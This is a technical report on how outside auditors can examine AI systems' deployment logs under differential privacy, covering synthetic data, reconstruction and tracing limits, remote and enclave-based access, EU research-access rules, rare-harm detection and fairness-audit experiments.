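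Opoku and Banahene tried this with 400 records. A simple method recovered 64% of the labels after 40 questions, 84% after 200, and all of them after 400. Guessing would get about half. A method that used the known range of the labels recovered all of them after about 240 questions.

This exposes the people in the sample and ruins the audit. Someone could build a "predictor" that looks up the recovered labels. It would make no errors on the sealed sample and could pass, despite being useless for people outside the sample.

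Light rounding of the answers did not stop the attack. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points prevented perfect reconstruction in at least 19 of 20 trials for every number of questions tested. A provider should therefore count and limit the questions and add noise to the answers. Differential privacy gives a rule for how much noise is needed. Opoku and Banahene suggest treating a sample as used up once the number of questions answered exactly from it reaches about half the number of records it contains.

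Auditors can keep some flexibility by listing possible follow-ups in advance. If the plan lists 100 alternative versions of the audit and lets the auditor pick one after seeing the sealed results, the margin in the earlier example rises from 0.026 to 0.035.

When auditors can query the AI system, they can collect new evidence instead of reusing old records. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets an auditor choose each test case after seeing the previous results and stop at any time. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the system performs badly on some group of inputs.

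For example, suppose the claim is that the system answers at least 90% of cases correctly in every sizeable group. The auditor's stake could start at 1, triple after each wrong answer and shrink by about 22% after each correct one. If the claim is true, the stake doesn't grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Three wrong answers in a row would take it to 27 and refute the claim. In some of the experiments, about 20 observations were enough.

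This can prove that a weak spot exists, but not how many users it affects. The test cases must also represent the group they come from. Synthetic prompts could serve as test cases, but the conclusion would then apply to groups in the synthetic data, which may differ from the real ones.

### Running the auditor's code where the logs are

Some questions need the full logs, such as those about the exact wording of conversations. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, built PySyft so that auditors can analyse such data without receiving it. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes the steps. The provider loads its logs onto a server and gives the auditor mock data with the same structure. The auditor writes code, tests it on the mock data and submits it to the provider. If the provider approves, the server runs the code on the real logs and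 the auditor downloads the answer.

*OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, reports a trial at LinkedIn and the video platform Dailymotion that ended in November 2023. The trial grew out of the Christchurch Call, an international effort against terrorist content online. Four outside researchers queried logs of how users interacted with the platforms' recommendation algorithms and received differentially private answers. Each company set its own privacy budget, which the PySyft software enforced.

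The case study concludes that privacy and trade secrets are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight, but it covers only two companies and four researchers, which is thin evidence for that claim. When OpenMined wrote the study, PySyft was still not ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. More importantly, the provider can reject a question or set a privacy budget too small to answer it. An auditor should ask for written rules on which analyses the provider may refuse, and should publish the refusals.

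A private synthetic dataset would make better mock data than invented rows. The auditor could find promising questions before submitting any code and would waste less of the budget on bugs. Remote access also keeps classifiers from learning a synthesizer's artefacts, because the auditor can train them on real conversations. A classifier may memorize some of those conversations, however, so it needs its own privacy protection before it leaves the server.

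Secure enclaves reduce the need to trust whoever runs the computer. According to OpenMined, the manufacturer burns a secret key into the chip, so outsiders can encrypt data that only this chip can read. The chip also produces a hash of the software it is running, so the provider and the auditor can agree on a program and check that the enclave is running it before they send any data.

An enclave is most useful when the evidence belongs to several organisations. A provider may not know its users' ethnicity or what later happened to their health, while a hospital or public agency does. An enclave can link the two sets of records without either organisation seeing the other's. Both still have to trust the chip's design and manufacture. For organisations that don't, OpenMined suggests secure multi-party computation, which does the same job with cryptographic software. Neither technique limits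 what the final answer reveals about a person, so the output still needs differential privacy.

### Legal access in the European Union

All these arrangements depend on the provider's consent unless a law requires access. Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act lets the regulator in the country where a very large online platform or search engine is established order it to give data to vetted researchers. The research must concern systemic risks, such as threats to public health, elections or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* explains that researchers must belong to a research institution and be independent of commercial interests.

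The Digital Services Act now covers at least part of ChatGPT. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and the additional obligations apply by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that many conversations involve no web search and that it is unsettled whether the chat function is covered. They argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

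Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports from a conference talk that the Act has no separate category for large AI platforms, so ChatGPT came under it as a search engine. Systems that score parole candidates or sort visa applications are neither search engines nor online platforms, so auditors can't use Article 40 to examine them.

Progress has been slow even for services that the law clearly covers. Before the process opened in October 2025, a survey by the Irish regulator, which oversees most of the designated services, found 103 researchers planning a total of 602 applications in the first year, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. By May 20, 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 applications and none had yet obtained data, according to a Commission official quoted in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*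 (Brandstätter, 2026).

DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the process, but the Irish regulator refused the request nearly four months later, on five of seven criteria. One reason was that the team had not shown enough independence from commercial interests.

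AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group, filed one of the first requests about an AI product. It asked for data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many read only Google's AI Overviews. In September, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that the group was already using vetted access for this work. If so, it must have obtained the data after the official's statement in May.

Auditors who need results within months should therefore not rely on Article 40 alone. They could apply for the real data and prepare their analyses on a synthetic release while they wait.

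### Matching questions to access

The right form of access depends on when the auditor can name the question and how much detail the answer needs.

| Audit question | Suitable access | What the auditor depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Averages that the auditor can list beforehand | Direct noisy answers, or synthetic data built for the list | An honest release |
| Averages of a smooth score over a few numerical fields, chosen later | Synthetic data with a Wasserstein guarantee | An honest release |
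| Up to about 1,000 averages, each chosen after the last | Direct noisy answers from an online service | A provider that stays online and answers honestly |
| A search through hundreds of thousands of groups | Private multiplicative weights | The same, plus enough computing power to store all the weights |
| A surprising pattern in the synthetic data | A verification server with budget set aside | Honest runs on the real logs |
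| Whether a predictor trained on synthetic data works on real people | A locked audit on a sealed sample | A sample that nobody has opened or used up |
| Whether the system fails on some sizeable group of inputs | Direct queries to the system, with a betting test | Realistic test cases, and the same system that users get |
| The wording of real conversations | Remote code on the provider's server | The provider's approval of each analysis |
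| Outcomes that another organisation recorded | A secure enclave | The chip's maker and the agreed program |
| Systemic risks of a very large service in the EU | A request under Article 40(4) | The regulator's approval, possibly after many months |

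## Limits on accuracy and on finding rare harms

Better synthesizers can reduce many of the errors described so far, but some limits apply to every differentially private release. The most important limit for safety audits concerns harms that affect only a few people.

### Too many accurate answers reveal the data

In 2003, before differential privacy existed, Dinur and Nissim proved that publishing enough accurate statistics about a dataset reveals most of it. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains how an attacker can reconstruct the data from those statistics.

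Suppose an attacker can identify 100 users and wants to learn which of them the system refused. For every subset of the 100, the attacker asks how many of its members the system refused, and each answer may be off by up to 5. The attacker then picks any list of refused users that gives counts within 5 of every answer.

That list must be right about at least 80 of the 100 users. Suppose it left out 11 people whom the system had refused. One of the questions was how many of those 11 people the system refused. The true answer is 11, so the published answer is at least 6. The list implies an answer of 0, which is more than 5 away from the published answer, so such a list is ruled out. The same reasoning rules out a list that wrongly includes 11 people. The list therefore has at most 10 errors of each kind, or 20 in total.

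This version of the attack takes 2^100 questions, which is too many to ask, but Dinur and Nissim found a fast version that needs only about as many random questions as there are users. It uses linear programming, a standard method for solving large systems of inequalities, to find values that fit the answers. The number of users whose values it gets wrong grows with the square of the error in the answers, so the attack works when that error is well below the square root of the number of users.

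For 1,000,000 users, the square root is 1,000 users, or 0.1 percentage points, so no private release can answer a million random questions with errors well below 0.1 points. Gaussian noise, at epsilon = 1 and the delta used earlier, gives each of a million answers a typical error of about 0.6 points, which leaves little room for improvement.

The attacker can ask about attributes they already know instead of names, as long as those attributes tell the users apart. They can also use counts for combinations of a few fields, which auditors often want. The fast attack works as long as at least 75% of the answers are accurate.

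This limit does not apply to histograms with few cells. The 10-field histogram described earlier is accurate to within 0.05 points for every possible model. About 1,000 users share each pattern, so an attacker can learn roughly how many of them the system refused, but not which ones.

Some of these researchers used reconstruction attacks against Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent such attacks with less noise than the theory requires. The US Census Bureau demonstrated a larger attack in 2018, which led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census. But preventing reconstruction is not enough to protect privacy. If a provider answered every question using data from a random half of its users, nobody could reconstruct the other half's data, but the answers might expose everyone in the half it used.

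*DPSyn* (2021), by a team that competed in NIST's privacy challenges, argues that this limit rarely matters in practice because analysts can usually accept errors large enough to prevent reconstruction. For a fixed error, the number of marginals a provider can publish grows in proportion to the number of users under the stricter definition of differential privacy, and almost in proportion to the square of that number under the weaker one. For example, if auditors accept a typical error of 0.1 percentage points at epsilon = 1, a provider with a million users can publish about 1,000 averages with Laplace noise, which meets the stricter definition, or 32,000 with Gaussian noise, which meets the weaker one. With ten million users, it can publish about 10,000 or 3 million.

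### More fields require more users

Even the share of "yes" answers in each field becomes harder to publish accurately as the number of fields grows. Without privacy, the number of people needed to estimate these shares from a random sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of fields. *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (Bun, Ullman and Vadhan, 2013) proves that under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, it grows at least with the square root of the number of fields, ignoring logarithmic factors. Under the stricter ε-differential privacy, where δ = 0, it grows in proportion to the number of fields.

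The proof uses an idea from the fight against film piracy. A distributor shoots each scene from two slightly different angles and gives every customer a copy with a different sequence of angles. Several customers might splice their copies together to avoid detection, but any scene that is the same in all their copies will also be the same in the pirated copy. A fingerprinting code is a way of choosing the sequences so that the distributor can still identify at least one of the pirates. The best codes need a number of scenes roughly proportional to the square of the number of customers.

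The same attack works on a dataset, with users in place of customers and yes/no fields in place of scenes. A private algorithm publishes the share of "yes" answers in each field, and the attacker rounds each share to 0 or 1. If every user answered "yes" in a field, the true share is 1, and a published share with an error below one half also rounds to 1. The rounded shares therefore follow the same rule as a pirated copy, and the tracing method can identify someone in the dataset.

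But the output of a private algorithm can't depend much on any one person. If someone else took the named person's place, the tracing method would still name the absent person too often for a secure code, which almost never accuses an outsider. So a private algorithm can't be this accurate if the number of fields exceeds roughly the square of the number of users. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) notes that tracing attacks on exact statistics led the US National Institutes of Health to take summaries of some genetic datasets offline.

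*Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy* (Steinke and Ullman, 2015) sharpened the result. For n users and d fields, the error in the shares must be at least about

√(d × ln(1/δ)) / (εn),

ignoring constants. With 1,000,000 users and 40 fields, this is only 0.0025 percentage points. But suppose a provider has 1,000 users and records which of 10,000 topics each one has ever mentioned. At epsilon = 1 and a delta of 0.0005, the formula gives an error of 28 points.

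Long lists of models require more users. Bun and colleagues show that for some lists of k models, an error of at most α requires at least about √d × ln(k) / (α²ε) users. For 40 fields, a million models and an error of one percentage point, that is about 870,000 users, compared with 138,000 for a random sample without privacy. The stricter definition raises the requirement to about 5.5 million. These figures ignore constants and smaller factors, but a provider with a million users probably can't guarantee much better than one percentage point on every list of this length. Private multiplicative weights, the method for answering questions as they come, almost reaches this limit under the weaker definition.

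### Accurate rows can be infeasible to compute

A provider may have enough users for an accurate release but no practical way to compute one. Ullman and Vadhan (2020) proved this for a simple class of questions in *PCPs and the Hardness of Generating Synthetic Data*, building on a 2009 result by Dwork, Naor and others. They assume, as much of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

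Under that assumption, no efficient private algorithm can always produce synthetic data accurate to within a certain fixed error for all pairs of fields. "Efficient" means the running time is at most polynomial in the number of fields.

The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. Suppose every real record consists of a message and its valid signature. If an auditor asks what share of the records have valid signatures, the true answer is 100%, so an accurate synthetic dataset must also contain validly signed records. The synthesizer must either copy these from the logs, which exposes users, or create new ones, which requires forging signatures and should be infeasible.

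Checking a signature involves many fields at once, so Ullman and Vadhan encode each record in a way that lets simple tests, each on a few fields, replace the full check. They also show that, on the hardest datasets, any efficient synthesizer that is accurate for all pairs must include a real record in its output, so even much weaker privacy definitions wouldn't help.

The difficulty comes from requiring the provider to produce artificial records rather than just counts. For 40 yes/no fields, the provider can easily add noise to the four counts for each pair of fields, or 3,120 counts in total. But it may not be able to find artificial records that match the noisy counts. *Computational Hardness of Private Coreset* (2026) extends this kind of hardness result from yes/no fields to continuous data.

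However, real logs do not consist of encoded signatures. *DPSyn* says the theorem does not rule out efficient and accurate synthesis on many datasets found in practice. *Private sampling* (2021) also reports that the problem becomes tractable for typical data.

Another way around the theorem is to require accuracy for most marginals rather than all. *Covariance's Loss is Privacy's Gain* (2021) proves that an efficient algorithm can do this under the stricter definition of differential privacy, given enough users. This guarantee is less reassuring for an audit, because the few inaccurate marginals might include those describing the group under investigation.

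### Declared classes that are easy to compute

Ghazi and colleagues show that the structure of the declared class can make accurate synthesis efficient even on the hardest datasets. A diagram of this structure has one dot for each field, one for each model, and a line from each model to every field it reads. Its treewidth measures how tangled it is. A diagram shaped like a tree has a treewidth of 1, and the number is very large when everything is linked to everything.

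If a provider can answer the declared models privately with error α, it can provably also produce synthetic data with error proportional to α. The additional running time is polynomial in the number of fields, the number of models and 2 to the power of the treewidth. Because it grows exponentially only with the treewidth, a table with many fields can still be easy to synthesize if the treewidth is low.

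For 40 fields, the difference is enormous:

| Declared class | Treewidth | 2 to the power of the treewidth |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals paired with each of the other 39 fields | 2 | 4 |
| Refusals and language combined with each of the other 38 fields | 3 | 8 |
| All combinations of answers within eight separate groups of five fields | 5 | 32 |
| All 780 pairs of fields | 39 | 550 billion |

An audit that compares one outcome across many groups is therefore among the easy cases. Requesting all pairs of fields as a precaution may make an exact guarantee impractical, although AIM and similar methods could still give good results. Even when treewidth is low, noise is still necessary, and the error can grow with the number of fields.

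### Three users with a severe failure

Ponomareva and colleagues describe differential privacy as keeping each person "hidden in the crowd". It also hides small groups, which is a problem for auditors. Adding or removing j users changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(jε), because the limit for one user applies j times. This property is called group privacy.

Suppose a chatbot told three of its million users to stop taking essential medicine, and all three were hospitalized. If the synthetic data is released with user-level epsilon = 1, including these users' records can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^3, or about 20. An auditor checks the synthetic data for such failures, using a test that raises a false alarm at most 1% of the time on any logs without the failure. With the three users removed from the logs, the test raises an alarm at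 most 1% of the time, so with them included it does so at most about 20% of the time. The auditor therefore misses the failure at least about 80% of the time, however good the synthesizer is.

Accepting a small delta barely changes this. For three users at epsilon = 1, the formula in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy* multiplies delta by about 11. With the delta used earlier, this adds less than 0.0003 percentage points to the chance of an alarm.

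Finding the failure is even harder if the auditor doesn't know where to look. Suppose the three users share a pattern in the 20-field histogram that nobody else has. Before rounding, their cell has a noisy count of 3 or more half the time. An empty cell has a count that high about 2.5% of the time, and nearly all of the 1,048,576 cells are empty, so about 26,000 empty cells also have counts of 3 or more. If the auditor investigated only cells with counts above about 13, there would be one false lead on average, but the real cell would pass that threshold only once in about 52,000 releases.

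A better algorithm can't solve this problem. Vadhan describes the general method of proof, called a packing argument. Suppose m users suffered the failure and all have the same pattern, and the release lets an auditor name the right pattern at least half the time, whichever pattern it is. If the provider removed those m users, the auditor would still name that pattern with a probability of at least e^(−m)/2. The same is true of every other pattern, and the probabilities of naming different patterns can't add up to more than 1. Therefore

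1,048,576 × e^(−m)/2 ≤ 1,

which means that m is at least 13.2. The failure would have to affect at least 14 users with the same pattern before any release at epsilon = 1 could identify the pattern even half the time.

In reality, the three users would probably have different patterns. If one field marked severe failures, the auditor could add up the cells where that field is "yes", but the noise in the total would have a standard deviation of 1,024 users. Setting negative counts to zero would also add about 260,000 nonexistent victims to the total.

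### What makes a rare harm visible

The most effective remedy is to count the harm separately and add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the count. The table below shows how often an auditor would detect the harm from this count, with the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate.

| Users harmed | Epsilon = 0.1 for the count | Epsilon = 1 | Epsilon = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% | 20% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 20% | 99.7% |
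| 10 | 2.7% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With three affected users and epsilon = 1, the count reaches the 20% limit, so no other private release could do better. Detecting the harm 95% of the time requires 7 affected users if the count uses the whole privacy budget, or 63 if it uses a tenth of it. Auditors should therefore reserve separate counts for a few of the most serious harms.

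Someone has to think of a harm before the provider can count it, and the provider needs a reliable way to recognize it. If three users in a million experience the harm and a classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of the others, the three real cases are mixed in with about 100 false ones. For very rare harms, the provider may need staff to check every flagged case before counting it.

A larger epsilon makes detection easier but weakens everyone's privacy. At epsilon = 3, the auditor would almost always detect the three cases, but an attacker's suspicion about an individual could rise from 50% to 95%.

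A rare harm is easier to detect with more users if it affects the same share of them. A failure that affects three users in a million would affect 30 in ten million, and a separate count at epsilon = 1 would almost certainly reveal it. But adding up half the cells in the 20-field histogram would still produce noise of about 1,000 users, so reliably detecting the same failure rate that way would take more than a billion users.

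A private release can't reliably expose a single incident. Detecting one affected user 95% of the time, with a 1% false alarm rate, would require an epsilon of at least 4.6. At that level, someone who initially saw a 1% chance that the user was affected could raise that estimate to 49%.

A synthetic dataset with no sign of a severe failure is weak evidence that none occurred. Auditors who investigate individual incidents need access to real records, for example through code that runs on the provider's server.

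### Errors for small groups

Noise also affects estimates of harms that are common within a small group. The noise in a count doesn't depend on the group's size, so the error it causes in a rate is inversely proportional to that size. Sampling error, which arises when the logs are a random sample of a larger population, grows more slowly as the group shrinks, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size.

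The following example assumes that the true refusal rate is 5% and that the noise in the number of refusals has a standard deviation of 50 users, about the same as in the earlier MST example with 40 fields.

| Users in the group | Standard deviation from sampling | Standard deviation from privacy noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.07 points | 0.05 points |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2,000 | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
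| 200 | 1.5 points | 25 points |

For groups of fewer than about 50,000 users, the noise added for privacy is larger than the sampling error. An auditor who reports only ordinary confidence intervals, which account for sampling error alone, would therefore be far too confident about results for minorities.

Synthesizers can also change how large a group appears to be. Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, tested PrivBayes and two neural network generators, DP-WGAN and PATE-GAN, at various privacy budgets and levels of imbalance between groups. The synthetic data sometimes narrowed the gap in size between the majority and the minority (a Robin Hood effect) and sometimes widened it (a Matthew effect).

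Noisy histograms can understate or overstate minorities, depending on how the provider treats small and negative counts. An auditor therefore can't assume that private synthetic data always understates minorities, and shouldn't apply a standard correction for it.

In both cases, classifiers trained on the synthetic data lost more accuracy for underrepresented groups than for others. Adding artificial records for a minority group provides no new information about its members. If a risk model that an auditor trains on the release works worse for one group, the synthesizer may be the cause.

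Auditors can reduce the risk by setting a minimum group size before the release. If the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 50 users, a group needs at least 5,000 members to keep the standard deviation of the noise in its rate within 1 percentage point. For smaller groups, auditors could ask for separate counts with a larger share of the privacy budget, or combine similar groups. Combining groups can hide differences between them, though, so it suits only questions about the combined group.

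## Tests of synthetic data in fairness audits

A fairness audit is a convenient test of synthetic data because researchers can calculate the same disparity on real and synthetic records and compare the results. In two experiments from 2025, researchers did this and reached opposite conclusions. Yuan and Wang call synthetic data "a good approximation of the original data in terms of fairness", while Zaccour and colleagues write in a summary of their work that "synthetic data is not the answer". Their measurements differed much less, and in both experiments large gaps between groups mostly disappeared from the private synthetic data.

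### Small average errors, missing disparities

Yuan and Wang used three public datasets: Adult (incomes of about 30,000 people from the 1994 US census), COMPAS (reoffending among about 7,000 defendants) and Diabetes (about 100,000 patients). They synthesized each at epsilon = 1 with MST, which measures single fields and pairs of fields that form a tree. They then ran five classifiers, which others had tuned on the real data, on the real records and on 100 synthetic datasets, and averaged the synthetic results.

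They compared women with men on six measures. For a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees), the gaps on Adult were as follows:

| Gap between the sexes in | Real data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a positive prediction | 0.193 | 0.011 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| False positive rate | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| True positive rate | 0.011 | 0.030 |
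| Share of positive predictions that are right | 0.194 | 0.032 |
| Share of negative predictions that are right | 0.110 | 0.030 |

The shares of men and women whom the model predicted to earn more than $50,000 differed by 19 percentage points on the real data and by 1 point on the synthetic data. An auditor with only the synthetic data would have concluded that the model treats the sexes almost alike.

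The favorable verdict rests on the average of the six errors, which stayed below 0.1 for every model. That is a weak standard, because many of the real gaps were small too. An auditor who never opened the data and reported no gap on any measure would also have stayed below 0.1 for four of the five models:

| Dataset and model | Average error of the synthetic data | Average error of always reporting no gap |
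|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 0.078 | 0.092 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 |
| Adult, nearest neighbours | 0.095 | 0.111 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.073 | 0.087 |
| Diabetes, random forest | 0.008 | 0.011 |

For Adult and COMPAS, the synthetic data improved on this guess by only about 15%. Some of the improvement may be noise, since the measures are absolute values and random variation alone pushes them above zero.

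The synthetic data also exaggerated some disparities. On COMPAS, the gaps in false and true positive rates were about 0.02 on the real data and 0.08 on the synthetic data, so an auditor can't assume that the true gap is larger than the synthetic one.

### Predictions that did not exist yet

Each of these measures compares the model's predictions between groups, and all except the share of people given a positive prediction also use the true outcome. Yuan and Wang point out that the original table contained the group and the outcome, but not the prediction. MST ran before the classifiers, so no marginal could include their predictions.

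The classifiers were run on the synthetic rows later. A classifier that uses a dozen fields will reproduce a gap between the sexes only if the combination of those fields differs between men and women as it does in the real data. MST measures a few of these relations and estimates the rest. The classifiers did not depend on the synthetic data, but nobody had specified them in advance, and MST was not designed to be accurate for them.

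Yuan and Wang expected the largest errors in the last two measures in the first table, because the prediction appears in both the numerator and denominator of those fractions. This was true for three of the five models, but for the random forest and the nearest-neighbour classifier on Adult, the share of positive predictions had the largest error.

In further experiments, the synthesizer measured group and outcome together. The paper reports that this made the data more accurate, even for one of the hardest measures on COMPAS, but gives no figures. This change can't solve the whole problem, because the synthesizer still has no record of the predictions.

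Their scheme also differs from a release by the provider because the auditor receives the real data, generates synthetic data from it and then deletes the original. This limits the damage if someone later breaks into the auditor's computers, and lets the auditor test future models. But an auditor who holds the real data can measure any existing model on it before deleting it, and no auditor can use the scheme if the provider refuses to share the logs.

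### Simulated audits of recidivism and health coverage

Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two classifiers. One predicted which of 25,835 people on parole in Georgia would reoffend, and the other predicted which of 221,702 low-income people in New York had public health insurance. They trained each classifier on 70% of the records and audited it on the other 30%, repeating this for 100 random splits. They calculated a 95% interval for each racial disparity from the real audit records, then replaced those records with poorer data and counted how often the results fell inside the interval.

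The study compared four generators, of which only PrivBayes is differentially private. PrivBayes was run at epsilon = 1 and 5 on 7,500 recidivism records and 20,000 insurance records. Its synthetic data suggested parity whether the real disparity was low or high. The other three generators captured only part of the difference.

Zaccour and colleagues also tested noisy confusion matrices. A confusion matrix counts true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so two groups need eight counts. As in a histogram, each person falls into exactly one cell, so the provider can add Laplace noise of scale 1/epsilon to each count and publish all eight.

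The following averages cover both datasets, low and high disparities, and three fairness measures:

| What the auditor receives | Results inside the baseline interval |
|---|---|
| A random 30% of the real audit records | 68% |
| A random 3% of the real audit records | 22% |
| Noisy confusion matrices, all audit records, epsilon = 0.05 | 84% |
| Noisy confusion matrices, 1,000 people, epsilon = 0.05 | 12% |
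| PrivBayes data, epsilon = 1 | 9% |
| PrivBayes data, epsilon = 5 | 8% |
| Gaussian copula data, no privacy guarantee | 9% |

Even the 9% for PrivBayes overstates how well it performed. Most of that figure comes from one low-disparity case, in which 84% of results fell inside the interval, presumably because the true gap was close to zero. Raising epsilon from 1 to 5 did not help, which suggests that too much noise was not the main problem.

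Zaccour and colleagues call results reliable if an auditor would be very unlikely to misjudge whether a disparity exists or whom it affects. For samples above 5,000 people, they found results reliable at epsilon = 0.05, where the noise in each confusion matrix count averages 20 people. With 1,000 people, they needed an epsilon of about 0.5, which reduces the average noise to 2 people. Even then, the exact values were rough, and only 8% to 63% of results fell inside the baseline interval, depending on the case. Much of this error comes from the small sample, since small samples of real records also did poorly without noise.

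A provider with a million users could publish confusion matrices at epsilon = 1 with an average error of one user per count. Such tables can be enough to act on. Zaccour and colleagues cite a 2021 investigation by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights into an algorithm that the tax authority used to detect childcare benefit fraud. The institute had only confusion matrices by gender, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. However, confusion matrices can't show why a disparity exists, and they cover only groups chosen beforehand.

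### How far the PrivBayes result generalizes

The two classifiers had fairly low racial disparities, so Zaccour and colleagues created the high-disparity cases by changing people's recorded race. They assigned 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group and the rest to the privileged group. Recorded race in these cases therefore depends largely on the classifier's output. In real data, a disparity more often arises because race is related to the classifier's inputs, such as employment or earlier arrests. The artificial relation might be easier or harder for a synthesizer to preserve than a real one.

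But the artificial cases don't fully explain PrivBayes's failure. It also did badly on the unaltered insurance data, where almost none of its results fell inside the baseline interval. The other generators detected some of the artificial disparity, so the altered records must have contained a signal that PrivBayes missed.

The result is strong evidence against using PrivBayes without specifying which relations matter. It is weaker evidence against private synthetic data in general, because Zaccour and colleagues did not test MST, AIM, or any synthesizer required to preserve the relation between group and prediction. Their samples were also small. At the same epsilon, noise of a given size is 133 times larger relative to 7,500 people than to 1,000,000. However, Yuan and Wang's figures extend the warning to MST when its input does not include the predictions.

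### Models trained on synthetic data

Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues reached a more favorable result for a different task in *Assessment of Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Utility and Fairness* (2023). They trained logistic regression models on synthetic data from seven private synthesizers, then measured the models' fairness on real and synthetic test records. One of the seven was MWEM-PGM, which combines MWEM with the network that Private-PGM uses to store a distribution. The table shows absolute gaps in the share of positive predictions at epsilon = 5, between the sexes on Adult and between races on COMPAS.

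| Data and synthesizer | Trained and tested on real data | Trained on synthetic, tested on real | Trained and tested on synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, MWEM-PGM | 0.189 | 0.168 | 0.159 |
| Adult, MST | 0.189 | 0.083 | 0.072 |
| Adult, PrivBayes | 0.189 | 0.051 | 0.035 |
| COMPAS, MWEM-PGM | 0.205 | 0.218 | 0.190 |
| COMPAS, MST | 0.205 | 0.182 | 0.101 |
| COMPAS, PrivBayes | 0.205 | 0.211 | 0.166 |

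The last two columns describe the same models, so the difference between them is the error from testing on synthetic data. This error is small for MWEM-PGM. But an auditor usually examines a model that the provider trained on real data, and this experiment doesn't show that synthetic records would reveal such a model's disparities. A model trained on synthetic records can't learn relations missing from those records, which probably makes its behavior easier to reproduce on similar records.

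Agreement between results on real and synthetic test records can also be meaningless. The gap on Adult was zero on both when the model was trained on data from PATE-CTGAN, a neural network generator, but Pereira and colleagues found that this model never predicted a high income for anyone.

Synthetic data can introduce a disparity. Pereira and colleagues altered the COMPAS outcomes to remove discrimination, and a model trained on the altered real data had a racial gap of 0.025. A model trained on synthetic data that MST generated from the altered data had a gap of 0.185 on real test records.

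More recent work has found similar results. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) trained classifiers on synthetic data from AIM and MST, at epsilons from 0.05 to 20, and measured their fairness on real test records. They found that privacy alone can make a classifier both less accurate and less fair, although standard fairness corrections partly reversed this. The experiment was about building models, not auditing them, but it matters to an auditor who can't query the provider's system and trains a copy of it on synthetic data, because any disparity in the copy might come from the synthesizer.

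### Releasing the predictions as a field

A provider can avoid the problem that Yuan and Wang identified by adding the audited model's predictions to the table before synthesizing it:

1. The auditor names the groups and the outcome to study.
2. The provider runs the model on every record and stores each prediction as a new field.
3. The synthesizer measures the marginal for group, outcome and prediction together.
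4. The auditor calculates disparities from the predictions in the synthetic rows, without running the model on them.

Deployment logs often make the second step unnecessary, because they already record what the system decided. In the running example, the refusal field records the audited system's own decision. The logged decision is also better evidence than a new prediction if the provider has since changed the model.

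With two groups and yes/no outcomes and predictions, the marginal in the third step has eight cells. These are the eight counts in the two groups' confusion matrices, and they are enough to calculate all six of Yuan and Wang's measures. The synthetic rows would therefore contain the statistics that Zaccour and colleagues found reliable.

Measuring this marginal uses little of the privacy budget. Suppose a dataset similar to Adult has 10,000 women and 20,000 men, and the provider measures the eight counts at epsilon = 0.1. The privacy noise in the gap in positive predictions has a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. Drawing the synthetic rows at random adds error with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. Both are much smaller than the 18 points that disappeared in Yuan and Wang's experiment.

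Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, tested fairness audits on synthetic data that MST and AIM generated from Adult and Folktables, a larger set of census records. They set both synthesizers to preserve the joint distribution of group, outcome and prediction, as well as those of 12 randomly chosen pairs of fields. At epsilon = 10, audits using the synthetic data had much smaller errors on all three fairness measures tested than audits that queried the model with invented profiles.

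This comparison was easy to win because epsilon was very large and every value in the invented profiles was picked at random. The paper also reports tests at epsilon = 1. On Folktables, the estimates from MST and AIM were unstable at intermediate epsilons, which the paper attributes to the noisy marginals. The 12 extra pairs also used privacy budget that could have gone to the most important marginal.

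Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also show why an auditor needs records that resemble the provider's users. They trained an income model on Californian data, then used data on people from other states to estimate its gap between men and women. The true gap was 0.01, but the estimates were off by about 0.13 on average. Synthetic records based on the provider's logs can avoid this error, so they can be useful even when the auditor can freely query the model.

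### Covering more groups

The eight counts describe only one pair of groups. In the 40-field table, the provider could measure the decision and the outcome together with each of the other 38 fields. If it split epsilon = 1 evenly across these 38 measurements and used Laplace noise, each count would be off by an average of 38 users. This noise would give the decision rate a standard deviation of about 0.06 percentage points for a group of 120,000 users and 3.8 points for a group of 2,000.

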